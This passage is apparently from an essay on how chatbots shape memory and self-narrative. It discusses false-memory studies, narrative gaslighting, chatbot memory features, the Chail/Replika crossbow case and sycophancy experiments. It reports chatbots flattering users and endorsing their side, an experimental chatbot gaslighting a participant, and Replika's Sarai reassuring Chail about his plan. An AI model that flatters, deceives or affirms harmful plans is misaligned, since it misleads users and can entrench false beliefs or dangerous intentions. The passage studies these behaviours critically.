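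Until somebody does this, the evidence shows only that both people and chatbots can create false memories, and that they seem to do it in the same ways, by repeating a false detail, elaborating on it and confirming it. This makes it hard to argue that suggestion by AI is different in kind from suggestion by people.

Scale might still distinguish chatbots from therapists, but therapists' mistakes can spread too. By the time of the verdict, the False Memory Syndrome Foundation in Philadelphia had received 13,000 calls in about two years from families who reported similar cases, according to the Roanoke Times. Nobody had verified all those reports, but they suggest that an idea about repressed memories had spread well beyond one clinic. It spread through many separate therapists, though some thought it was nonsense. If an update led a popular model to apply the same idea, there would be no colleagues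 to disagree.

### Narrative gaslighting

A listener can also damage someone's life story without adding anything false to it. Regina Fabry calls it narrative gaslighting when a listener undermines a person's confidence in her ability to tell reliable stories about herself. The listener may question what she remembers ("You weren't even there") or how she interprets it ("You always take things the wrong way"). In Osler's summary, the person begins to doubt herself, and someone else may then be able to manipulate her story.

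A chatbot that always agrees makes its users more confident, whereas gaslighting makes them doubt themselves. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) observes that when people remember together, they confirm to each other that this is how things were. A chatbot can give the same feeling of confirmation without having been there, and in extreme cases this helps to sustain delusions. The police chatbot did both, praising people who were wrong and arguing with the participant who doubted the tattoo. It appealed to records she couldn't see, which is a typical gaslighting move. It would take many such conversations, though, to make someone lose trust in their own life story, as Fabry describes.

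Osler thinks this can happen even without a conversation. Her example is a phone that automatically arranges family photographs into a short film with sentimental music. Somebody leaving an abusive relationship might watch one and begin to doubt her memory of the relationship, because the pictures all show smiles and holidays. The photographs are genuine, but people rarely take them during bad times. Osler calls this environmental narrative gaslighting, and it can happen without anybody trying to deceive her.

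Whether Holly Ramona suffered narrative gaslighting depends on whether her father abused her. If he did not, the people who dismissed her doubts talked her out of a sound judgement about her past. If he did, the people who later insisted that therapists had implanted her memories were undermining a true story. Ramona resented the implication that anyone could have made her believe in a rape that never happened.

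### Who can be held responsible

Gary Ramona knew whom to sue: Isabella and Rose, who had treated his daughter, and the hospital that had provided the room. An expert could testify that the therapists had fallen short of their profession's standards. His main difficulty was that he had not been their patient. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dredging the Past* describes the case as the first in which a court ruled that therapists using recovered-memory treatment owe a duty of care to someone they are not treating.

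The defendants' objections were reasonable. Rose said reassurance is a proper part of any professional's work with a client, and the hospital's lawyer denied that therapists have to investigate whether their clients' memories are true. The head of a therapists' association warned that therapists who fear lawsuits from their clients' relatives can't put the client first. Holly objected for a different reason, saying, "If anyone should be held responsible for their memories, it should be me." The verdict protected her father by treating other people as partly responsible for her beliefs.

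Suppose a daughter instead comes to believe in her father's abuse during months of conversation with a chatbot. In an experiment like the one with the police chatbot, the researchers who wrote the instructions would clearly be responsible. Outside the laboratory, responsibility is harder to assign, because one company may have trained the model and another may have built the product, while the daughter typed in the details and perhaps asked leading questions herself. The chatbot has no licence that could be revoked, and it belongs to no profession whose standards an expert could apply to it. Her father could sue one of the companies, as other families have done over different harms, but a court would first have to decide whether the company owed him any duty. Gary Ramona also had to establish that he was owed a duty, so courts or legislators could close this gap.

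The father of a chatbot user might have better evidence than Ramona did. In Napa, the jury heard conflicting accounts of who had first mentioned abuse, and there was no recording of the amytal interview. Conversations with a chatbot usually leave a transcript. If the user or the company has kept it, a court could see who raised the subject and how the chatbot replied when the daughter had doubts. The transcript would not show whether her father had abused her.

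## Young adults who ask a chatbot to interpret their lives

Some young adults ask a chatbot what their lives mean. One, in Norway, pasted a 5,000-word autobiography into ChatGPT and wanted to know whether the patterns in it made sense. None of the volunteers in the false-memory experiments did this; they were remembering a filmed robbery or an article.

### Sixteen interviews in Norway

Kvietkute and Ness (2025), in *Encountering Generative AI*, interviewed that person and 15 others, 11 women and five men in all, aged 20 to 25. They recruited participants with posters on a university campus and accepted only people who regularly used ChatGPT for reflection or something else that mattered to them emotionally. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, participants described specific times they had turned to ChatGPT and how it differed from talking to a person. The researchers grouped their answers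 into themes, and no substantially new themes came up after about nine interviews.

Kvietkute and Ness, two researchers at the University of Bergen, posted their article online in December 2025, before it had been peer reviewed. They published it in the peer-reviewed journal *Societies* on 14 January 2026. Readers can't check the interpretation against the full interviews because the researchers keep the raw data private to protect the participants.

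In many of their questions, participants assumed that there was something to explain. One asked why they always fell for unavailable partners, and another asked whether a childhood experience could explain how they reacted now. Participants also asked about voting, degree courses and whether certain sexual practices were normal, and one had asked the day before how to bake potatoes. Kvietkute and Ness were struck that participants did not clearly separate trivial questions from serious ones.

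Several participants thought they had gained something from these conversations. One had noticed new patterns, although some of the links seemed a stretch, and another described ChatGPT as a mix of diary and therapist. Others were less impressed, and one complained that it "always tries to find links, even when they might not be there". We should expect this, because a model trained to give helpful answers will usually supply patterns when asked about them. A simple check would be to give people interpretations of their own autobiography and a stranger's, without saying which was which. If people found both equally insightful, their sense of insight would depend little on the facts of their own lives.

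Kvietkute and Ness conclude that participants valued ChatGPT's interpretations for stimulating thought, whether or not they were true. That seems a sensible way to use them, but it may be hard to sustain, because memory research shows that people easily forget where an idea came from. Someone who considers a chatbot's suggestion that her father's absences explain her choice of partners may still remember the explanation a year later, but forget that it came from a chatbot or that she had doubts.

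The researchers also distinguish between consulting ChatGPT, for instance to set out the arguments for each option, and letting its recommendation replace one's own reasoning. Most participants were somewhere in between. One asked for arguments but insisted, "I still decide." Another sometimes did what ChatGPT said because it was easier than thinking everything through.

Those remarks are mainly about decisions, and it is easier to keep the final say over a decision than over an interpretation. A voter knows when she is choosing a party, but people rarely decide at a particular moment to see themselves as afraid of closeness, so they may not notice that they have accepted someone else's view.

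The interviews can't show how common any of this is among chatbot users, because only people who already used ChatGPT in this way could take part. Most participants were also students, who may be more inclined than other people to reflect on what they are doing.

### From counselling talk to joint storytelling

All 16 participants described past conversations from memory. Alex Georgakopoulou, who studies storytelling at King's College London, instead analysed her own conversations with ChatGPT. *No, I don't think you mentioned that before* (Georgakopoulou, 2025) follows a story of betrayal that she told and retold with ChatGPT over five months.

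At first, ChatGPT's replies were fairly generic and impersonal. Later the exchanges became much more like two people telling a story. ChatGPT joined in judging the characters and their actions, offered new angles on the events and used more emotional language. The exchanges also began to refer back to earlier ones, and Georgakopoulou pays particular attention to ChatGPT's memory features, which carried details into later conversations.

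Judging the characters together goes beyond what the guest did at Nadia's dinner and is closer to how Nadia and Sam tell the railway story as a pair. Unlike Sam, ChatGPT had only the teller's account. The same would be true of a friend who had never met the other people involved.

This study covers one story, told by an expert on storytelling who was watching for changes of this kind. It does not establish whether the changes came from the memory features, the growing detail of her own messages, or any updates to ChatGPT during those five months. Researchers could find out more by asking many people to tell a story over several months, with memory switched on for half of them.

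### What a memory feature stores

Chatting with a language model doesn't change the model itself, so it doesn't learn about a user the way a friend does. Products with persistent memory get around this by storing text outside the model. They can save short notes, such as "has a sister in London", or search earlier conversations for passages that seem relevant to the user's new message. The system then adds the notes or passages to the text the model processes before it replies. If the system doesn't retrieve a stored detail, that detail won't affect the reply.

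Osler imagines that she has often told ChatGPT she is trying to be a better sister. When she later asks what to do with a free weekend, it might suggest visiting her sister in London or calling her brother in Singapore. A good friend might make the same suggestion for much the same reason.

Users can typically read the saved notes, delete them or switch the feature off. They have less control over a system that searches old conversations, since there may be no list of what it has picked out about them. If the company stores notes and conversations separately, deleting a conversation may also leave behind a note based on it. In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) describe ChatGPT's memory as a feature designed to give users more control and more helpful replies. They interviewed 20 users because it was unclear how people thought about the feature's effect on privacy. In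 the Norwegian interviews, some participants deleted chats or held back sensitive details, while another thought nobody was likely to care about one user among millions.

Other people would like chatbots to remember more. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, interviewed 17 young adults in the United States, aged 20 to 25, with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. One man wanted the chatbot to keep a profile of the person he was asking about, so that he wouldn't have to explain that person's situation every time. Another thought its memory could help him notice when he kept bringing up the same problem.

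Memory can also make a chatbot feel like someone the user has a history with. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied what teenagers write on Reddit about AI companions, chatbots used as friends, partners or confidants. The title lists three things that can make the relationship feel mutual, even if the AI has no feelings: the companion responds to what the user has just said, the two seem to have a past together, and the companion seems to be somebody in particular.

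The researchers took 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which they had selected from 895,600 posts in 260 Reddit communities. Users wrote about comfort, recognition and trying out identities, but also about dependence and about companions replacing other people. These numbers don't show how often teenagers have such experiences, because the researchers searched for words that suggested attachment, distress or overuse. They also didn't know the writers' ages, so they used a language model to judge from the text whether each writer was probably between 13 and 17. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenagers' posts were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts teenagers had written.

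### A sister's memory

Osler says her sister would agree that she is a bossy older sister, but might doubt her if she claimed to be a quiet one. The sister formed this view by growing up with Osler, and she remembers things that Osler never told her.

A chatbot's memory of a user comes mostly from the user. If someone spent six months telling ChatGPT that she was the quiet one in her family, its notes would include that description. It could still contradict her if it found that in March she had described organising everybody's holiday over their objections. This is a useful check, and rereading a diary offers a similar one. But it works only if she told the chatbot about the holiday and the system retrieves the story at the right moment, whereas a sister who was there could remember the holiday herself.

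The sister may be wrong even though she was there. She may misremember the holiday, or call every decision bossy because she wanted to make it herself. She also has her own story to protect, in which she may be the reasonable one. But when the sisters disagree, they can ask each other what they saw, and they can ask their brother, whereas a user who disagrees with a chatbot's note can only correct or delete it.

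An advantage of a chatbot's memory is that users can delete notes from it. A woman can delete an old note that she is bad with money, but not her sister's memory of lending her the rent. If she deletes every note that embarrasses her, however, the chatbot will have little left to challenge her with.

### Deferring to a machine that seems impartial

Osler worries that people will give chatbots too much authority over their stories, which would be a form of Byrne's narrative deference. A chatbot seems partly like another person, so its interpretations can feel personal to the user. It also seems impartial and has vast training data, so people might trust it more than they would trust a friend with the same opinion.

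Osler thinks this trust is misplaced because a chatbot's training data contain other people's prejudices about race, gender and sexuality, and about which kinds of life are normal. When a mother says that women who do not have children will regret it, her daughter knows this is her mother's opinion. If a chatbot suggested the same thing, the daughter might take it for a neutral observation about people in general.

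The Norwegian interviews support only part of this. Participants liked ChatGPT's apparent neutrality, but mainly because they could ask it things without embarrassment. Several doubted how much it could know about them. The participant who sometimes did what it said reported doing so for convenience, and never claimed that it was objective. Deferring to ChatGPT to save effort may be just as bad for someone's independence as deferring because it seems objective, but warning that person about biased training data probably wouldn't help much.

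One man in Liu and Ishfaq's study comes closer to what Osler has in mind. He asked a chatbot to assess an argument he'd had, accepted its conclusion that he was in the wrong, and apologised. On other occasions it agreed with him, which made him surer of his position, and he told the other person that they could ask the chatbot. He was treating it as a referee, although it had only his side of the story. Still, its conclusion that he was wrong in the first argument counts against the idea that chatbots always flatter their users.

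Other participants in the same study didn't want the chatbot to act as a referee. One woman asked for several interpretations, or for a question such as "what do you think?" A man objected to chatbots that declare something a deal-breaker, because he wanted to decide that himself. Another didn't want the chatbot to portray the person he had quarrelled with as a villain.

Even the man who apologised wasn't deferring in Byrne's full sense, unless the argument was central to his life story. The questions about childhood and unavailable partners are more likely examples of such deference, but Kvietkute and Ness quote nobody who gave ChatGPT's answer more weight than their own view of their past. So the interviews show that some young adults leave decisions and judgements about quarrels to chatbots, and that they ask for the kind of interpretation they might one day defer to.

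However, interviews could easily miss this kind of deference. Someone who has fully accepted a chatbot's interpretation may regard it as her own, and most people would rather say they make up their own minds. Researchers would learn more by comparing what the chatbot wrote with what people wrote about themselves before and after months of such conversations.

It isn't clear that scepticism protects people either. Namvarpour and colleagues found that users could still feel guilt, obligation or grief when they knew a companion was artificial. Those are feelings about a companion rather than beliefs about oneself, and the Norwegian participants mostly used ChatGPT as an adviser. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a user who says "it's only a program" is unaffected by what the program tells her.

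People who already doubt themselves may be the most likely to defer to a chatbot. PsyPost's *How relying on ChatGPT affects human memory and critical thinking* describes Farhat's interviews with 45 people in France, aged 18 to 25, who used ChatGPT every day. Notebookcheck's *Study links heavy dependence on ChatGPT with increased self-doubt and social isolation* covers what appears to be the same study. Participants who depended heavily on ChatGPT reported more self-doubt and isolation, while those who used it for brainstorming reported gains in confidence and creativity. Because the interviews took place at one point in time, we can't tell whether heavy use makes people doubt themselves, people who doubt themselves ask ChatGPT more often, or each makes the other worse.

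### Narrative railroading

Osler also worries about "narrative railroading", her term for the way algorithms can steer a person's story in a direction set by their past behaviour. Her example is TikTok. If someone watches a few videos about pottery, the app shows them more, and a passing interest may become part of how they see themselves.

She introduced the idea for personalised feeds, but it might also apply to a chatbot with persistent memory. For example, a 19-year-old who is upset after a break-up might tell a chatbot that she is afraid of commitment, and the system saves a note. Two years later she turns down a job abroad, mostly because her father is ill. The chatbot connects this with her fear of commitment. She agrees that the connection is plausible, and the system saves that too. The next time she hesitates about something, the system has two pieces of evidence for this fear,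 although the second came from the first.

Osler cites Anna Bortolan's suggestion that old digital records can also support someone's sense of who they are during depression. For instance, when someone can't believe that a depressive episode will pass, a mood tracker might show that earlier ones passed after a few weeks. But Osler also imagines someone who has been depressed for years and has recorded it in diaries, artwork and mood data. When that person begins to feel better, the records may make it harder to tell a new story about being happy. A chatbot with access to this material could help or hinder, depending on what it retrieved and when.

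Railroading by chatbots is a reasonable prediction, but neither study tested it, and the interviews offer little evidence for or against it. Neither study followed anyone over time, and the participants quoted worried about generic advice, dependence and privacy rather than about a chatbot holding them to an earlier version of themselves. The man who wanted to know when he kept bringing up the same problem was asking for something similar. It might do him good, depending partly on whether the chatbot could also tell when the problem had changed.

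Families do the same thing. Osler herself points out that relatives can keep bringing up someone's childhood mistakes until she struggles to see herself as an adult. Maya's mother, for example, might still be telling the dog story at Maya's wedding. A family is harder to deal with in one respect, because Maya can't delete "makes a fuss" from her mother's memory as she could from a chatbot's. But her mother may see her handle a crisis calmly and change her view of Maya without being asked, whereas Maya or someone else would have to tell a chatbot about the crisis.

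### What young adults gain

Comparing chatbots only with attentive sisters and good friends would be unfair, because many people have no one like that to talk to at two in the morning, and some who do would not want to wake them. Participants in Norway said that asking ChatGPT was easier than bothering someone. A person who can put a worry into words straight away may understand it better by the time she talks to a friend.

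Privacy from judgement is a separate benefit. A young man who wonders whether he really wants to finish his degree can try out the idea without his parents worrying about it for a month. A therapist would allow him the same freedom, but he would have to pay and make an appointment. The company that runs the chatbot may still be able to see what he writes, and so may people near his screen. One man in Liu and Ishfaq's study hid his list of past chats in case somebody nearby read it. A woman in the study protected other people by calling them "person A" and "person B".

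Chatbots may help someone most when the people around her describe her wrongly. A controlling partner can discourage every story in which she copes on her own, and a family can refuse to believe that she is ill. She may need to tell her own version elsewhere before she can defend it to them. One woman in Liu and Ishfaq's study used a chatbot to find information to help her explain to her family that her experience was legitimate. Osler thinks a chatbot might also help lonely people feel recognised, since they can feel that nobody sees them as individuals with projects and values.

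The people who most need an alternative to their family's story may also be those whom the training data describe worst. A chatbot could help a gay teenager express something he can't say at home, but then suggest a future that fits other people's expectations better than his own. Osler's worry about bias matters more for him than for someone whose life resembles what most people write about. This risk is a reason to test how chatbots respond to such users, rather than to send them back to relatives who won't listen.

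Liu and Ishfaq asked their participants to design the help they would want by arranging cards on a digital board. The participants wanted a chatbot to prepare them for difficult conversations, calm them down before an argument and gradually help less as they learned to manage. Some already used chatbots in similar ways. One man reworded the phrases he liked from a chatbot's suggestions, and one woman had learned a way of disagreeing with her family that she could use without help.

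This doesn't show that young adults generally want chatbots to send them back to other people. Participants could change or reject the cards, but the researchers' scenarios had already steered them toward that view by describing the chatbot's job in those terms. In the conflict scenario, for example, the user turns to the chatbot for help deciding how to respond, and "not to take your side".

In practice, people's behavior is more mixed. Some of the Norwegian participants asked ChatGPT about small matters instead of a friend, which leaves the friend knowing less about their lives. In the American study, a woman used a chatbot to research her medication and later stopped taking it, because she thought it wasn't working and it made her lose her appetite. She had told her doctor she would look into it but didn't think she had said how, so the doctor had no chance to correct anything the chatbot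 had got wrong.

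## Jaswant Singh Chail and the companion that agreed with him

Someone who confides a plan only to a chatbot gives other people no chance to object. On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer approached Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He had written in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, an AI companion he had created about three weeks earlier on the app Replika.

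### From Amritsar to Windsor

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) dates Chail's plan to early 2021. Chail had visited Amritsar with his family in 2018 and was angry about the massacre that British troops had carried out there in 1919. He told a psychiatrist that killing the Queen would avenge the massacre and give his life a purpose. He applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and several branches of the armed forces, partly to get close to the royal family, but none offered him a job. By his later account, he began to believe in about April that he was a Sith Lord, one of the villains of the Star Wars films. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas", and on 9 November he bought the crossbow.

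Chail joined Replika on 2 December, so Sarai can't have given him the idea or prompted him to buy the weapon.

On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin, and asked whether it still loved him and thought he was a good person. According to Osler, it replied, "Absolutely I do." On 13 December he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and Sarai replied that it didn't think so. Five days later he asked whether it loved him only because of its programming. Sarai answered that it was "a robot through and through", but the next day it told him their love was real. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him this would be all right.

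But Sarai did not agree with everything. When Chail said on 11 December that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, though it also agreed that they would be united in death. Chail later told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered hearing that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this explanation, so Sarai's replies, which may have helped to keep the plan going, also seem to have helped to end it.

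Chail told his own version of the story in the journal, which he tried to send to his sister a few hours before the break-in. He began it with "I am Darth Chailus", but he also mocked his homemade mask and average fitness, called himself delusional and asked who he thought he was. In one entry he wrote that he would remove the parts where he was lying. The court accepted that he might have rewritten other parts to fit a particular narrative, so the journal is poor evidence for his claim that he had been planning the attack since he was at school.

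### What the court found about Sarai

Three psychiatrists gave evidence and disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic. Christian Brown, who was treating him, thought he had been psychotic and that his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement Sarai appeared to give. Nigel Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought Chail was not psychotic and knew he was talking to an AI. But he too thought its supportive programming might have reinforced Chail's intentions.

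Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by 25 December and had become so no earlier than September. One of Chail's delusions was that he was communicating through the chatbot with an angel, whom he would join after death. But Hilliard also found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years, to begin in hospital. He recorded what the psychiatrists had said about encouragement, but did not himself find that Sarai had caused the attack or made it more likely.

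News reports could make the chatbot's role seem larger. The Star's *Man who took crossbow to kill Queen jailed* (2023) said the court had heard that Sarai "spurred on" Chail. LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence* said the relationship took place in the months before the attack, although it had lasted 23 days. Lee (2023) reported for the BBC that Brown called the relationship "really pertinent" to the diagnosis of psychosis, but a belief can be a symptom of an illness without causing it.

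Osler also goes further than the judge. She calls Sarai a "willing co-conspirator" that helped Chail refine the details of his plan, and quotes it as calling the plan "very wise" and Chail "very well trained". Neither of these quotes from Sarai appears in Hilliard's remarks. The nearest thing to practical help in the remarks is a line from Chail's journal saying that Sarai had told him his target would be at a castle. Hilliard did not say whether this affected where Chail went.

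It isn't clear that this came from the app. Chail said that since childhood he had seen and heard three male figures and a female one, which may have begun as imaginary comforters after a trauma. He told doctors he believed the female figure and Sarai, his Replika companion, were the same person. About six weeks after his arrest, the men had gone but Sarai remained, and it disappeared only after he began taking antipsychotic medication. So Sarai was partly software and partly a figure Chail had known for years, and we can't cleanly separate what each contributed.

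### Delusions that two parties keep going

Osler uses the case to develop her idea of distributed delusion. She starts from distributed cognition, the theory that some thinking and remembering takes place across a person and the tools or people they rely on, as when Nadia and Sam tell the railway story together. How far thinking is distributed depends on things like how often someone uses the tool, how much they trust it and how closely it fits them. Osler argues that if two people can share a memory in this way, a person and a chatbot can share a false belief.

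Sometimes the chatbot introduces the error. It might remind a forgetful user of his favourite museum in New York, which doesn't exist, and show him a generated picture of himself there. In Chail's case the error was his own, but Osler thinks the chatbot helped keep it going in two ways. It stored his plans for him to consult, as a notebook would. It also answered him as another person would, and people use one another to check what is real. For example, when Osler hears a ringing noise, she asks her partner whether he can hear it too or whether her tinnitus is getting worse.

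Unlike a partner in the same room, a chatbot usually has to start from whatever the user types. Osler gives the example of someone who asks how to recover a fortune that she says her mother has hidden in a Swiss vault. The chatbot suggests talking to her mother and hiring a lawyer, without questioning whether the fortune exists. The user then seems to have a second opinion, although the chatbot has only accepted her premise. In her chapter on self-knowledge, Osler describes this as a narrator having too much control, the opposite of the narrative deference she also worries about.

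This is a convincing description of how a chatbot can make a private belief feel shared. Osler also speculates that Sarai's confirmation may have helped Chail to act on his belief, but this is less convincing. Psychiatrists have long noticed that people often don't act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler remarked that none of the patients who thought they were generals had tried to behave like one. But Chail had applied to the armed forces and bought the crossbow before he joined Replika, so he was already acting on his plan. His messages make it plausible that Sarai helped him to persist, which is a smaller claim.

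We also needn't accept that Sarai was literally part of his delusion. The delusion lasted for weeks after his arrest, when he presumably no longer had the app, so it can't have depended on the software for long. Osler says that readers who reject distributed cognition can still accept her main warning, that chatbots affect people's stories about themselves by building on what they are told.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

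Chail's claim to be an assassin was unusual, but many people ask chatbots who was right in an argument. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often language models take the user's side in such conversations. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user beyond what the facts support.

They tested 11 models on three sets of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that newspaper columnists or Reddit users had also answered. When the human advisers took a clear position, they endorsed what the writer had done 39% of the time. The models' average was 47% higher, which seems to mean 47 percentage points. The third set contained more than 6,000 statements about actions such as deceiving or hurting someone, and the models endorsed 47% of those on which they took a clear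 position.

The second set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. But the models could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", so random answers would also have cleared about half the writers. To show that the models favoured the writer, rather than just disagreeing with Reddit, the researchers would also have needed posts where the forum had sided with the writer.

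On the other two sets, they left out replies that took no clear position. For a typical model, these made up most of the replies on the first of the two, but the pattern held when they counted the replies in other ways. They ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Companies have since released many new models, so we can't tell from these rates how often a chatbot takes the user's side today.

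### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects on people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a chatbot's verdict on it. In another, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. In both experiments, they randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that took the participant's side or one that opposed it. The table compares participants whose chatbot sided with them to those whose chatbot opposed them.

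| What participants reported | Imagined quarrel | Their own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's moral character | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

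A woman who left an old friend out of her birthday dinner could tell this as a story about protecting a pleasant evening or about hurting someone who had been loyal to her. If she talks it over with the chatbot that agrees, she is more likely to settle on the first version and less likely to ring her friend. One reason may be that the agreeable chatbot less often mentioned the other person and how they might see things. Participants were about as likely to call the agreeable chatbot objective or fair as the one that disagreed, which supports Osler's worry that people mistake a chatbot's opinion for a neutral one.

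The comparison makes it hard to say how much of this is due to flattery. The researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the woman would have heard either that she was justified or that she had behaved badly. Part of the gap may come from people who lost confidence after criticism, and no group talked to a balanced chatbot or went without one. The researchers also deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, in which some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. They asked people straight after the conversation what they intended to do, and didn't check whether anyone later made up.

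Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They found that, overall, the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. They also found that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer study that looked at people's close relationships over weeks of use. Participants who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot felt good at the time, but they became no more intellectually humble and no closer to the people in their lives. Given a choice, most preferred the sycophantic chatbot to more balanced ones because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, rather than because it gave better advice.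 The worry that people could satisfy Baylis's equilibrium constraint by choosing flatterers is therefore realistic.

They may not have been fooled, though. In the experiment that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes, participants easily told highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. They tended to like chatbots that seemed excited and dislike obsequious ones. Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to how much they liked a chatbot. People who discuss ChatGPT's flattery online are divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9.5% of the discussions it covers and approval in about 10%. ChatGPT had deeply convinced one user that a project would succeed. Others considered validation a legitimate technique that therapists also use.

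### Whether chatbots cause or worsen delusions

UNU's *The echo chamber in your pocket* treats the experiments by Cheng and colleagues as confirmation of a theoretical paper from MIT, which describes how an agreeable chatbot could draw a user into a delusional spiral. The experiments can't confirm this. A woman who becomes surer that she was right about a birthday dinner has not lost touch with reality, and none of the measures in the table would detect whether she had.

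Most of the evidence about delusions comes from individual cases. UNU mentions clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who have described heavy chatbot users with delusions, including a young woman with no psychiatric history who was hospitalized. Osler discusses Eugene Torres, who also had no psychiatric history and, after long conversations with ChatGPT, came to believe he was trapped in a simulation. In an abstract for the workshop at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität, Jakob Ohlhorst argues that people trust chatbots as authorities partly because they answer so fluently. He cites a report of a man who, at a chatbot's prompting, stopped taking his medication and cut off all social contact.

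These cases are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how often chatbots contribute to delusions, or whether they do at all. A person who is becoming ill may sleep badly, avoid friends and spend all night typing, so heavy use could be an early sign of the illness. Journalists also have little reason to write about people who confided a strange idea to a chatbot and then forgot about it. UNU repeats the argument that even a fraction of a percent of users would amount to millions of people, but nobody has established the fraction. Researchers would learn more by following people at high risk of psychosis, reading their conversations with permission, and checking whether their beliefs became stronger after a chatbot agreed with them.

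Kathleen Murphy-Hollies gave a talk called "AI does not cause or exacerbate delusions" at the same workshop in November 2025. According to her abstract, chatbots may affect what a delusion is about, but they neither cause delusions nor make them significantly worse. Books, films and other media have long influenced the content of delusions in the same way. She concludes that changing the models will do less to solve the problem than we might suppose.

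Chail is a good example for her. Star Wars gave him the idea of being a Sith, and nobody concludes that the films made him psychotic. He already believed in an angel, and Replika gave it a name or a voice. But Chail also asked Sarai whether he was delusional, which he couldn't have asked a film, and got a reassuring answer. Holly Ramona also had doubts after her amytal interview, and the people around her talked her out of them. If Sarai's answer made Chail less likely to question himself or look for help, it made his illness worse without changing its content. We don't know that it did, and he was still calling himself delusional in the journal he tried to send on Christmas morning.

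People can confirm one another's delusions too. Psychiatrists have traditionally used the term *folie à deux*, or madness of two, when someone comes to share the delusion of a person close to them, often a relative. Ohlhorst called his talk "Folie à 1", presumably because a chatbot has no mind and so only the user can be deluded. Osler mentions cults and conspiracy theorists, and couples who grow more confident in a false memory because they share it. A flattering friend might also have told Chail that he wasn't mad.

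Osler replies that it takes effort to find people who will go along with a strange belief, whereas an AI companion is available at once and ready to agree. A friend would also have had a reason to tell Chail's sister, because he could have gone to prison for helping or lost someone he cared about. But people with something at stake can ignore their reasons to object. Members of cults have a great deal to lose, and they still confirm one another's beliefs for years.

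### Whether better settings would be enough

Companies can make chatbots less agreeable. Cheng and colleagues made GPT-4o critical instead of supportive by rewriting its instructions. It is less certain that companies will want to do this, because people said they were more likely to return to the version that agreed with them. Osler accepts that better design could reduce sycophancy and make chatbots check what users tell them. The University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* quotes her deeper worry that chatbots have not lived among people, and so lack the experience to judge when to go along with someone and when to push back.

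The two chatbots in the experiment illustrate her point. Both received only one side's account of the same kinds of quarrel, and neither could find out what had happened. One approved and the other condemned. Changing the setting changed the verdict but gave the chatbot no better grounds for it.

Therapists have a similar problem, since they rarely meet the people their clients complain about. But a therapist can see that a client has lost weight or shaved his head, and she can ask to speak to his family. A chatbot could at least ask what the other person would say, or admit that it has heard only one side. That would be better than what either chatbot did in the experiment, though the chatbot would still have to rely on the user's answers.

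None of this would have prevented a chatbot from challenging Chail. It could have questioned whether he was a Sith assassin without knowing him, and by 17 December he had told Sarai that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. His family did not learn this by living with him. They could see that he had little energy, but he told them he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. The app had the information but needed to respond differently, and perhaps needed a way to alert a person, as Kai.ai's system does when a user seems to be in acute distress.

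The woman with the birthday dinner is harder to help because her story is believable, and she may have left out that the friend had lent her money that week. A less agreeable chatbot might ask whether there was anything else she should mention, but the friend would bring up the loan.

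## When a company changes or withdraws the AI: Replika and GPT-4o

In February 2023, Luka, the company that owns Replika, changed the app, and many users found that their companions would no longer respond to them as lovers. A companion that had flirted with its user the day before now answered, "let's change the subject".

### Replika in 2023

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) traces the change to an order from the Italian Data Protection Authority. On 3 February, the authority told Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. It gave the company 20 days to meet its requirements and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue.

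Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, though it had sold the feature as part of a subscription. It gave no warning, and many users didn't know why the feature had been removed or how long the change would last. People who had never paid for it also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let everyone who had signed up before February go back to their original companion. Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026).

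### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

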